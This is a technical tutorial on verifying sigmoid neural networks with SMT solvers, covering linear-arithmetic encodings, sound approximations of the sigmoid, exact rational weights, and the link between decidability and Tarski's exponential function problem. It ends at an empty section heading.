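# Translating neural network inference into SMT logic: uninterpreted functions and linear approximations of the sigmoid

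## What a solver is asked when a neural network is verified

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some range. Testing checks only a sample of these inputs and leaves infinitely many untried. One way to get a proof is to write the network and the rule together as a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, functions or other objects has a solution.

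A person must be able to write the rule down. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in a picture, so complete correctness is an unrealistic goal for a network that does this. Narrower rules can still be written down. For example, a classifier should keep its answer when a few pixels change slightly, and a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

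The difficulty of the proof depends a good deal on the network's activation function. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reported that SMT solvers had until recently handled only toy networks of fewer than ten neurons. Their solver, Reluplex, handled much larger networks and verified safety properties of a controller for a prototype of the aircraft system ACAS Xu. But Reluplex was built around ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces, and the paper noted that attempts on networks with the curved sigmoid function had "proved far less scalable".

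### The network and its sigmoid

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers (the weights), then adds up the products and one more fixed number (the bias). The neuron applies an activation function to this total, called the pre-activation, and passes the result on. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f turns the input vector x into f(Ax + b). The last layer often has no activation function and outputs Ax + b.

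Training sets the weights and biases before verification starts, so the solver treats them as constants, like the 2 in 2x. Without the activation functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

The network that serves as the example from here on has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y:

```
z1 = 2x          h1 = σ(z1)
z2 = 2x − 1      h2 = σ(z2)
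y  = h1 − h2
```

Both hidden neurons have weight 2. Their biases are 0 and −1. The output neuron has weights 1 and −1 and no activation function. The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Its graph is a flattened S. Far to the left it runs just above 0, it climbs through 1/2 at z = 0, and far to the right it runs just below 1. It always rises and never reaches either limit. Some values, with the slope of the curve at each point:

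| z | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(z) | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| slope | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.018 |

The table shows the symmetry σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so rotating the graph half a turn about the point (0, 1/2) leaves it unchanged. The slope at z is e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))², which equals σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). A product p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2. So the sigmoid is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4.

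### Three properties with known answers

Each of these is a claim about every x from −1 to 1:

- Property A: y ≥ 0.
- Property B: y ≤ 0.3.
- Property C: y ≤ 0.24.

A is true. The pre-activation z1 is always exactly 1 more than z2, and the sigmoid rises, so h1 is larger than h2.

B is also true, and the slope bound is enough to show it. A curve with slope at most 1/4 rises by at most 0.25 over a distance of 1, so y cannot exceed 0.25, which is below 0.3.

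Checking C requires the exact maximum of y. The derivative of y with respect to x is 2σ′(2x) − 2σ′(2x − 1), which is zero only where the sigmoid has the same slope at both pre-activations. That slope depends only on the distance from 0 and shrinks as the distance grows. Since the two pre-activations differ, they must lie equally far from 0 on opposite sides. This gives 2x = 1 − 2x, so x = 0.25. At that point y = σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.2449, so C is false by about 0.005.

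Testing can easily miss this violation. At inputs of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the network outputs about 0.072, 0.150, 0.231, 0.231 and 0.150, all within the limit of 0.24. The inputs that break the limit lie between roughly 0.103 and 0.397, so they fall between the test points 0 and 0.5. Adversarial attacks are directed searches for inputs that break a property, and *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that an attack that finds nothing does not show that the property holds.

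A network this small can be checked without a solver. It is useful for testing a translation because the right answers are already known, so a wrong answer reveals a faulty translation.

### What an SMT solver does

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which sets out the common input language of these solvers, defines the SMT problem as checking whether a formula is satisfiable in the context of a background theory. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. The theory is the set of rules that fixes what the symbols mean. The symbol "+" has no fixed meaning without such rules, but under the rules of real arithmetic it means addition, and "x < x" can never be true.

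Widely used solvers include Z3, from Microsoft, and cvc5, a university project. A solver returns one of three results. *Sat* means that it has found a solution, whose values the user can then request. *Unsat* means that it has proved there is no solution. *Unknown* means that the search was inconclusive, perhaps because time ran out or because the solver's methods do not cover the formula, so the user can conclude nothing about the network from this result.

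Three theories matter for sigmoid networks.

**Linear real arithmetic** (LRA) has real variables that one may add, multiply by constants and compare. Take

x + y ≤ 1 and x − y ≥ 2.

This is sat, with x = 2 and y = −1 as one solution. Adding the condition y ≥ 0 makes it unsat, because subtracting the second inequality from the first leaves 2y ≤ −1. Formulas may also contain "or" and "not", which create much of the solver's work. Deciding LRA formulas without quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, but Albarghouthi describes the algorithms as very efficient in practice and able to scale to large formulas.

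**Nonlinear real arithmetic** also allows variables to multiply each other. A small example is

x · x = 2.

This formula is sat, but only with x equal to √2 or −√2, neither of which is a fraction. In linear arithmetic, by contrast, a formula whose constants are all fractions has a solution in fractions if it has any solution. The best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Polynomials also do not include e^(−z), so even polynomial arithmetic has no symbol for the sigmoid.

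**Uninterpreted functions** are function symbols with almost no meaning attached. The one rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs. So

a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b)

is unsat whatever f may be, while "f(0) = 5 and f(1) = −3" is sat, because nothing forbids such a function. Solvers can combine theories. The formula "x ≤ y and y ≤ x and f(x) ≠ f(y)" is unsat, but it takes arithmetic to see that x equals y and the rule for functions to see the contradiction.

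SMT-LIB's *Logics*, the catalogue of standard fragments, has a short name for each of these, in which the prefix QF means "quantifier-free". QF_LRA is linear real arithmetic, QF_NRA is nonlinear real arithmetic, QF_UF is uninterpreted functions alone, and QF_UFLRA is uninterpreted functions with linear real arithmetic. This last combination, UFLRA for short, will be important for the sigmoid.

### From a property to a search for a counterexample

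The properties to prove have the form "for every input, if the input satisfies the precondition P, the output satisfies the postcondition Q". A solver given a quantifier-free formula looks for a single solution, which seems unsuited to proving a claim about infinitely many inputs.

Negation fixes this. The claim fails exactly when there is an input that satisfies P and whose output breaks Q. So the formula to hand over is

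network and P and not-Q,

where "network" stands for the equations that tie the output to the input. For property B, that comes to

```
P:        −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
network:  z1 = 2x,  z2 = 2x − 1,
          h1 = σ(z1),  h2 = σ(z2),
          y = h1 − h2
not-Q:    y > 0.3
```

Suppose a solver could take this formula exactly as it stands and returned unsat. Then no x between −1 and 1 would give an output above 0.3. This is what property B states, so an unsat result is a proof of property B.

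For property C, the last line changes to y > 0.24, and the correct answer is sat. The solver might return x = 0.25 with y ≈ 0.2449, or any other x for which y > 0.24. Such an x is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network once. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies the same approach to a toy ReLU network with two inputs between −2 and 2. The property is that the output always exceeds −5, so the solver searches for inputs that give an output of −5 or less.

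The literature uses Q in two ways. Albarghouthi uses it for the desired postcondition, as here. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses it for the negation of the desired property, so the solver receives the conjunction of the network, P and Q. Under both conventions "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, but mixing them up makes a proof look like a refutation.

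### When the formula only approximates the network

Two of the equations for property B, h1 = σ(z1) and h2 = σ(z2), belong to none of the three theories. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is an open problem whether any algorithm can always decide such formulas exactly. In practice, an encoding has to replace the sigmoid with something the solver can handle, so the solver's answer may prove less about the original network.

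A verification method is *sound* if its proofs always hold for the network that was translated. It is *complete* if it always ends with a definite answer. A method that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Usage varies here too. Isac and colleagues require a sound algorithm to be right when it returns sat as well. Albarghouthi also applies the terms to the formula itself: an encoding is sound if it captures everything the network can do, and complete if it adds no behavior the network lacks.

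An *enclosure*, or over-approximation, is a looser constraint that allows every input-output pair of the sigmoid and some others. The crudest useful one is 0 < h < 1, which ignores how h depends on z but never excludes a true value. If the formula is unsat with an enclosure, it is also unsat for the real network, so any property proved this way holds for the real network.

A sat reply for the approximated formula does not automatically carry over to the real network. If the formula for property B uses the enclosure 0 < h1 < 1 and 0 < h2 < 1, a solver may return x = 0, h1 = 0.9, h2 = 0.1 and y = 0.8. The real network at x = 0 has h1 = 0.5 and h2 ≈ 0.269, and its output is about 0.231. A solution of the approximated formula that the real network does not produce is a *spurious counterexample*. Property B is still true here, but the enclosure is too loose to prove it.

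A *substitute* is a simpler function that replaces the sigmoid. It can be too high at some inputs and too low at others. One example is the line 1/2 + z/4, with outputs limited to between 0 and 1. It matches the sigmoid's value and slope at z = 0, but it is too high at z = 2, where it gives 1 instead of 0.881, and too low at z = −2, where it gives 0 instead of 0.119.

A property proved for a network that uses a substitute for the sigmoid may not hold for the original network. One example is the property "if x = −1, then y ≤ 0.05". The pre-activations are −2 and −3, and the substitute gives 0 for both, so y = 0 and the solver returns unsat. The sigmoid network outputs about 0.072 at that point, which violates the property. The solver's result is correct for the substitute network, but applying it to the sigmoid network also requires a bound on how far the substitute can differ from the sigmoid.

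The work therefore starts with encoding the weighted sums and the property, which linear arithmetic can express exactly. The next step is to choose how to handle h1 = σ(z1) and h2 = σ(z2): leave σ uninterpreted, enclose it between bounds, replace it with another function, or use a solver that handles the exponential function by internal approximation. After the solver runs, the last step is to work out what its result proves about the network with the true sigmoid, and about the program that implements it, which rounds its numbers.

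## Writing the weighted sums and the property in linear arithmetic

The formula has one real variable for each input and two for each hidden neuron, one for its pre-activation and one for its activation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls these the backward-facing and forward-facing variables, since the first connects the neuron to the previous layer and the second to the next layer. An output neuron without an activation function needs only one variable.

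Each weighted sum becomes one equation between these variables, such as z2 = 2x − 1, which is linear because the weights are constants. This encoding has hardly changed since 2017. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) and *MUC-G4* (2025) both write the weighted sums of ReLU networks as linear constraints.

Albarghouthi notes that the size of the formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) trained a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 392 and 196 neurons, and 10 outputs. If the outputs are plain weighted sums, encoding this network takes 1,970 variables and 598 equations containing 386,120 weights.

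The input region adds two inequalities per input, a lower and an upper bound. For example, the condition |x − c| ≤ 0.1 keeps a pixel x close to its original value c. Linear arithmetic has no absolute value, so we write this condition as x − c ≤ 0.1 and c − x ≤ 0.1.

The negated property comes last. For property B it is y > 0.3. The inequality must be strict because with y ≥ 0.3 the solver would report a false violation for a network whose output reaches 0.3 but never exceeds it.

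### The file for the running example

Here is property B in SMT-LIB. The comment marked GAP stands where the sigmoid belongs.

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)

; variables
(declare-const x  Real)   ; input
(declare-const z1 Real)   ; pre-activations
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)   ; activations
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y  Real)   ; output

; input region: -1 <= x <= 1
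(assert (<= (- 1.0) x))
(assert (<= x 1.0))

; weighted sums of the hidden layer
(assert (= z1 (* 2.0 x)))
(assert (= z2 (- (* 2.0 x) 1.0)))

; GAP: conditions that tie h1 to z1 and h2 to z2

; weighted sum of the output neuron
(assert (= y (- h1 h2)))

; negated property B
(assert (> y 0.3))

(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so `(* 2.0 x)` means 2x. Each `assert` adds a condition, and the solver searches for values that meet all of them. For property A, the last assertion becomes `(< y 0.0)`, and for property C, it becomes `(> y 0.24)`. `get-model` returns the values of a solution. If the result is `unsat`, there is no solution, so the solver prints a harmless error.

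The file is sat because nothing yet connects h1 and h2 to the input, so a solver can pick h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and get y = 1. Running it at this stage is still useful because a sat result shows that the conditions don't already contradict each other. If someone swaps the input bounds by mistake and writes 1 ≤ x ≤ −1, no x satisfies them, so every query returns unsat and every property appears proved.

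The second line sets the logic to QF_LRA, which allows whole numbers, decimals and fractions as coefficients (Tinelli, 2010). If an uninterpreted function symbol represents the sigmoid, the line must set the logic to QF_UFLRA instead.

Programs that generate such files often write numbers in the wrong notation. In the grammar of SMT-LIB (2026), `-0.5` is a name, like `x`, so a negative constant has to be written as `(- 0.5)`. Decimals also have no exponent notation, so a weight that Python prints as `1e-05` has to be written as `0.00001`.

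The weights can also end up in the wrong order. In a blog post that passes a small network from the Python library Keras to Z3, Zucker found that Keras stores its weight matrices transposed. The mistake caused an error message because the layers had different sizes. With layers of equal size, the script would have run but described a different network. A good check is to fix x to one value in the file and compare each z with the real network's sums.

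### Stored weights as exact fractions

A trained network stores its weights as floating-point numbers, often 32-bit. Every finite floating-point number is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two, so it is rational and linear real arithmetic can represent it exactly.

Suppose a weight was meant to be 0.1. No 32-bit floating-point number equals one tenth, so the computer stores the nearest one, 13421773/134217728, which is 0.100000001490116119384765625. Python's `as_integer_ratio` method returns the two whole numbers, and the file can use them as `(/ 13421773 134217728)`.

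Writing `0.1` in the file would give the solver a different number from the stored weight. In *Reals* (Tinelli, 2010), SMT-LIB's theory of real numbers, every decimal denotes an exact real number, so `0.1` is exactly one tenth. A Python program that reads `0.1` into a 32-bit variable rounds it back to the stored weight, but an SMT solver does not round it.

Rounding the weights to short decimals can therefore produce a valid proof about a network that differs from the trained one. In the running example, suppose training had left the weight on h1 at 1.0004 instead of 1, and the property were y ≤ 0.245. A script that prints three decimals would write the weight as 1.000. The output of the encoded network peaks at about 0.2449, so the property holds, but the trained network reaches about 0.2452 at x = 0.25 and violates it.

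Wide layers make this worse because the errors add up. Rounding to three decimals changes each weight by at most 0.0005. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, that can shift the pre-activation by as much as 0.392 and the sigmoid's output by nearly 0.1.

Exact fractions slow solvers down because they must be multiplied and divided repeatedly, and their numerators and denominators can become very long. Katz and colleagues say exact computation is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point computation. Reluplex therefore used floating point, measuring the accumulated error at intervals and correcting it when it grew too large, though they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. A safer way to gain speed is to round the weights to shorter numbers first, then verify and deploy the rounded network. With or without this step, the fractions represent only the stored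 weights, not the rounding that a running network applies to the sums it computes.

### Why ReLU has an exact encoding

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A case distinction captures this completely:

(z > 0 implies h = z) and (z ≤ 0 implies h = 0).

If the running network used ReLU in place of the sigmoid, two lines would fill the gap, with `ite` standing for "if, then, else":

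```
(assert (= h1 (ite (> z1 0.0) z1 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (> z2 0.0) z2 0.0)))
```

Within each case only linear conditions remain, and solvers deal with those quickly. To prove y ≤ 1 for this ReLU network, a solver has to show that y > 1 is impossible in all four combinations:

| z1 | z2 | output | why y > 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x − (2x − 1) | the output is exactly 1 |
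| positive | not positive | 2x | z2 ≤ 0 means 2x ≤ 1 |
| not positive | positive | none | z1 is always larger than z2 |
| not positive | not positive | 0 | 0 is below 1 |

Each additional neuron can double the number of combinations, so n neurons give up to 2^n. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLU neurons each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. A solver does not always need to check every combination, but in practice this growth still makes solving harder. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calls the plain SMT encoding straightforward to write but hard to solve.

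Katz and colleagues tested general SMT solvers and Reluplex on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight and never took longer than 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference to both the general solvers' lack of direct support for ReLU and their use of exact arithmetic, so it reflects more than the time spent on case distinctions.

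Reluplex avoids most of the cases by postponing them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a pair z and h temporarily break the ReLU rule during the search. It then repairs broken pairs one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after its pair has needed five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. The Marabou framework adopted this method in 2019 and extended it to any piecewise linear activation function. According to Grundt and colleagues, Marabou also delays each split as long as it can, because many splits may turn out not to matter for the property.

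No finite list of linear cases reproduces the sigmoid, because no stretch of its curve is straight.

### When a sigmoid can be removed

Many networks apply a sigmoid to their final score y, so that the output lies between 0 and 1 and people can read it as a probability. A property that compares this output with a fixed threshold does not need the sigmoid. Since σ always rises, σ(y) ≥ p holds exactly when y is at least the point where the curve reaches p. Solving p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) for y gives that point:

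y = −ln(1/p − 1) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 the fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so σ(y) ≥ 0.9 means the same as y ≥ ln 9, which is about 2.19722. For p = 0.5 the threshold is exactly 0.

The number ln 9 is irrational, so the file needs a rounded value. The negated property is y < ln 9. Rounding up to y < 2.1973 keeps every violation in the search, so an unsat result proves the original property. Rounding down to y < 2.197 would exclude scores from 2.197 up to ln 9. At y = 2.197 the sigmoid is about 0.89998, so a network could violate the property with that score and still pass.

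An upper limit, σ(y) ≤ 0.9, requires rounding the threshold down instead. The negation is y > ln 9, and the safe version is y > 2.1972. In both cases, the rounded threshold must make the property slightly harder to satisfy than the original, so a score between the rounded and true thresholds can cause a false alarm.

Comparing two outputs is even simpler, because σ(a) > σ(b) exactly when a > b. Grundt and colleagues trained networks that advise a train to brake when the score for braking is at least as high as the score against it. If both scores pass through sigmoids, comparing their pre-activations gives the same advice and requires no rounding.

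Hidden sigmoids generally have to stay in the formula because their values enter further weighted sums. In the running example, y is the difference h1 − h2, and knowing which of the two is larger does not show whether they differ by more than 0.3. Property A is an exception because it reduces to z1 ≥ z2, which can be proved in linear arithmetic alone. Properties B and C depend on the size of the difference, so both sigmoids remain.

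### Choices that affect the solving time

A classifier's robustness property says that the correct class keeps the highest score. Its negation is a disjunction saying that at least one rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. Grundt and colleagues split this into one query per rival. They took 20 images of digits, let every pixel vary by 1% of its full range, and wrote nine queries per image, or 180 for each network. The property holds for an image only if all nine queries return unsat, while a single genuine counterexample refutes it. Splitting removes the disjunction from each formula and lets the queries run in parallel. If one query runs out of time, the answers for the other rivals can still be used. However, a solver has to process the same network nine times per image.

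It also pays to bound every pre-activation before the solver starts. Ehlers does this with interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. A positive weight carries a lower bound to a lower bound, and a negative weight swaps the two. In the running example, x between −1 and 1 gives

```
z1 from −2 to 2         h1 from 0.119 to 0.881
z2 from −3 to 1         h2 from 0.047 to 0.732
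y  from −0.613 to 0.834
```

with the sigmoid values rounded outward, so that the ranges miss nothing. They already prove a weak property such as y ≤ 0.9 without any solver. They do not prove property B. The true outputs lie between about 0.072 and 0.245, and the computed range is much wider because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent. It combines the highest h1, which occurs at x = 1, with the lowest h2, which occurs at x = −1.

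The ranges for z1 and z2 show which part of the sigmoid each neuron can reach, so an approximation of the first sigmoid has to be good only between −2 and 2. In a ReLU network, the same ranges can remove case distinctions. For x between 0.1 and 0.4, z1 is always positive and z2 always negative, so neither neuron needs one. Ehlers gets narrower ranges than interval arithmetic by minimising and maximising each neuron's value under a linear approximation of the whole network. This takes more work, since it requires solving two optimisation problems per neuron.

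Long sums caused an unexpected delay for Grundt and colleagues. Their solver, iSAT, searches by narrowing intervals and also accepts the exponential function. Its third version, iSAT3, breaks each formula into constraints with one operator each, linked by extra variables (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2015). Adding 784 terms from left to right gives a chain 783 additions deep, while adding them in pairs, then pairing the results until one sum remains, gives a tree 10 levels deep.

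Grundt and colleagues found that iSAT tended to build the lopsided version, and that its preprocessing time rose exponentially with the number of terms. After they changed the solver to build balanced sums, preprocessing took much less time. Solving did too, for reasons they had not yet worked out. The growth was still exponential in both versions, and sums of more than 4,096 terms exhausted the 16 GB of memory. Bracketing the sums evenly in the file is easy to try with a solver of this type, though the solver may rearrange them when it reads them. It probably matters less for solvers based on the simplex method, which store each weighted sum as a single row of coefficients.

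## Why the sigmoid has no exact translation that solvers can always decide

ReLU fits into linear arithmetic because it consists of two straight pieces, but an exact formula for the sigmoid needs a richer language. That language helps only if it is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer for any formula in it.

The obvious candidate is polynomial arithmetic, where variables may multiply each other. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*, recount how the logician Alfred Tarski proved this arithmetic decidable in a 1951 work. He showed that every formula with "for all" or "there exists" is equivalent to a finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities without them. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + 1 = 0" means the same as b² ≥ 4.

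### Polynomials cannot define the sigmoid

Suppose some polynomial formula were true exactly when h = σ(z). A short argument leads to a contradiction:

1. By Tarski's result, the formula reduces to finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities.
2. For each z, only one h may fit. Strict inequalities cannot single out one value, because a slightly larger h would satisfy them too. So every point of the curve satisfies at least one of the equations. Multiplying the polynomials in these equations together gives a single nonzero polynomial P with P(z, σ(z)) = 0 for every z.
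3. Replacing σ(z) by e^z / (1 + e^z) and clearing the denominators gives aₙ(z)e^(nz) + … + a₁(z)e^z + a₀(z) = 0, where each aₖ is a polynomial and aₙ is not zero everywhere.
4. Now divide by e^(nz) and let z grow. Exponentials outgrow polynomials, so every term after the first shrinks towards 0. Then aₙ(z) must shrink towards 0 as well, which no nonzero polynomial does.

Limiting z to a range such as −2 to 2 does not help. The sigmoid is analytic, so a polynomial equation that holds along any stretch of its curve holds along all of it.

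Adding a symbol for the exponential function lets us translate h = σ(z) exactly, as h · (1 + e^z) = e^z. But nobody knows whether the enlarged language is decidable.

### Solutions that fractions cannot express

A solver that computes with fractions also has trouble writing down exact answers. The survey *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, states the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885. The theorem implies that e^q is transcendental for every nonzero fraction q, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. So e^q is irrational, and σ(q) is too, because if σ(q) were a fraction p, e^q would be the fraction p/(1 − p).

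In the running example, the trouble affects every input. The pre-activation z1 is always z2 + 1, and e^z equals h/(1 − h), so

h1/(1 − h1) = e · h2/(1 − h2).

If h1 and h2 were both fractions, e would be a fraction too, which it is not. So no input gives a solution made up entirely of fractions. Property C (y ≤ 0.24) is false, yet a solver limited to fractions cannot write out a complete counterexample.

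A solver for polynomial arithmetic can handle some irrational solutions exactly. For example, it can store √2 as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2" and calculate with that description. It can't describe a transcendental number this way, because such a number is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients.

The solver can still prove that property C is violated, because four-digit bounds on h1 and h2 are enough. At x = 0.25, h1 is at least 0.6224 and h2 is at most 0.3776, so y is at least 0.2448.

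### Ties that no number of digits can settle

By increasing its precision, a solver can eventually decide any property of the form y ≤ c, with each input between two fixed limits, unless the largest output equals c exactly. If some output exceeds c, testing more and more inputs with increasing precision eventually finds a violation. If the largest output is below c, dividing the input range into smaller and smaller pieces and bounding the output on each eventually gives a proof. If the largest output equals c, neither search ends.

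A network with h1 = σ(x), h2 = σ(−x) and y = h1 + h2 always outputs exactly 1, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so the property y ≤ 1 is true. But even bounds on σ accurate to a thousand digits leave room for an output slightly above 1, so they cannot prove the property.

A person can see the symmetry immediately, but an algorithm that always stops would have to recognize every tie of this kind, including those that arise through several layers of sigmoids. The running example has no such ties with a decimal limit, because its largest output, σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 2σ(0.5) − 1, is irrational.

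### The equivalence with Tarski's open problem

Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison remains decidable after adding the exponential function. This question, known as *Tarski's exponential function problem*, has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations exactly when the theory of the reals with the exponential function is decidable. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, and NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

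One direction turns a network into a formula. Isac and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has three inputs:

```
b1 = x1 − x2     f1 = ReLU(b1)
b2 = x2 − x3     f2 = ReLU(b2)
b3 = f1 − f2     f3 = σ(b3)
y  = 4·f3
```

The query asks whether inputs between 0 and 1 can give an output between 1 and 2. Everything except f3 = σ(b3) is already linear or a case distinction. Isac and colleagues replace that equation with

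(e^(b3) + 1) · f3 = e^(b3).

An algorithm for Tarski's problem, which concerns deciding formulas over the reals with the exponential, could decide the translated formula. Here the answer is sat, since setting all inputs to 0 gives y = 4σ(0) = 2. Tanh and NLReLU have similar translations, so the same algorithm would also verify networks that use them.

The other direction starts with an arithmetic formula and rewrites it using only activation functions and linear arithmetic. The example is e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. Isac and colleagues first give each part a name:

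p = e^a,  q = e^b,  r = e^(a+b),  r = p · q.

Now the activation functions have to express exponentials and products. The key is the natural logarithm. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. For x between 0 and 1, three functions combine:

```
σ⁻¹(x)      =  ln x − ln(1 − x)
2·tanh⁻¹(x) =  ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
NLReLU(x)   =  ln(1 + x)
```

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third gives ln x. The inverse functions don't have to be added to the logic, because a formula can introduce an unknown a and require σ(a) = x, which makes a equal to σ⁻¹(x).

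The logarithm lets us rewrite p = e^a as ln p = a. For positive p and q, we can also rewrite the product r = p · q as ln r = ln p + ln q, and a few case distinctions cover zero and negative numbers. An algorithm that could always verify these networks would therefore also decide formulas with products and exponentials.

One gap remains, because a verification query is only about whether a solution exists, while formulas in Tarski's problem can combine "for all" and "there exists" in any way. The logician Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula in the reals with the exponential has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no general way to compute it. They instead use the function e^(1/(1+x²)), for which Wilkie and Angus Macintyre had shown how to find the equivalent formula. Bollig simplifies the proof by allowing "for all" in the network specifications.

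For networks that use only sigmoids, the theorem establishes just the first direction, that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable. A negative answer would not show that verification is undecidable, because verifying sigmoid networks might be easier than the full problem. The second direction needs NLReLU, which is uncommon in practice, and Isac and colleagues name its removal as future work.

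### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

Macintyre and Wilkie gave a conditional answer to Tarski's question in 1996. They showed that the theory of the reals with the exponential function is decidable if *Schanuel's conjecture*, a statement from the 1960s about numbers and their exponentials, is true.

Schanuel's conjecture states that if the numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then the list β₁, …, βₖ, e^β₁, …, e^βₖ contains k algebraically independent numbers. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if a sum of rational multiples of them is 0 only when every multiplier is 0. They are algebraically independent if no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals 0 when they replace its variables.

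Karimov and colleagues give the example of ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5, which are linearly independent. Their exponentials are 2, 3 and 5, which are rational and so cannot contribute to algebraic independence. The conjecture therefore implies that the three logarithms are algebraically independent, so no nonzero polynomial in them equals 0. Computing enough digits of such a polynomial's value always shows whether it is positive or negative. In general, the conjecture implies that when two expressions are exactly equal, there is an algebraic reason that a search can find.

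Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm relies on this. It reduces the question of whether a solution exists to whether one expression, built from variables and their exponentials, has a real zero. It then searches for a separate system of equations that isolates a candidate point, approximates the point by Newton's method, and checks whether the expression is exactly 0 there or just very small.

The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that this search ends. Karimov and colleagues stress that the algorithm's answers are correct even if the conjecture is false. In verification terms, the algorithm is sound, and it is also complete if the conjecture holds.

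Macintyre and Wilkie also found a weaker condition that is equivalent to decidability. For each such check, an algorithm must be able to compute a threshold below which any value must be exactly 0. A solver could then calculate how many digits are enough to confirm a tie. The threshold always exists, but nobody has proved that an algorithm can always compute it.

Berarducci and Gallinaro reached the same conditional result in a different way. They list axioms for the real numbers with a function that equals its own derivative and has the value 1 at 0. Under one group of these axioms, every nonempty bounded set that a formula can describe has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, the axioms are enough to prove or refute every statement in the language. An algorithm can then decide any statement by going through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement or its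 negation. This works in principle but is impractical for a network.

The June 2026 version of their paper still assumes the conjecture, and Bollig's 2026 lecture notes list the status of Tarski's problem as unknown. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm wrote in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) that the decidability of exact verification for smooth activations "rests on contested hypotheses". "Contested" may be too strong for Schanuel's conjecture. According to Karimov and colleagues, leading number theorists of the 1970s thought it very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since.

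### Open does not mean undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every instance of it. Nobody has proved this for the theory of the reals with the exponential function, though such a proof exists for the reals with the sine function.

Karimov and colleagues explain that polynomial arithmetic becomes undecidable once formulas may use sine on the whole real line. The sine is 0 exactly at the whole-number multiples of π, so the formula

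for all w, if sin(w) = 0 then sin(x · w) = 0

is true exactly when x is a whole number. The language can then ask whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can always answer that.

The same trick cannot work with the exponential function, because no formula over the real numbers that uses it can pick out the whole numbers. Wilkie's results imply that any set such a formula defines consists of finitely many intervals and single points, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. This rules out one way of proving that the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is undecidable, but it does not prove that the theory is decidable.

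Sine is less of an obstacle to decidability on a bounded interval. Macintyre and Wilkie have an unpublished proof that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, the theory of the reals with the exponential remains decidable when sine and cosine are added on such an interval.

### Networks with one hidden layer

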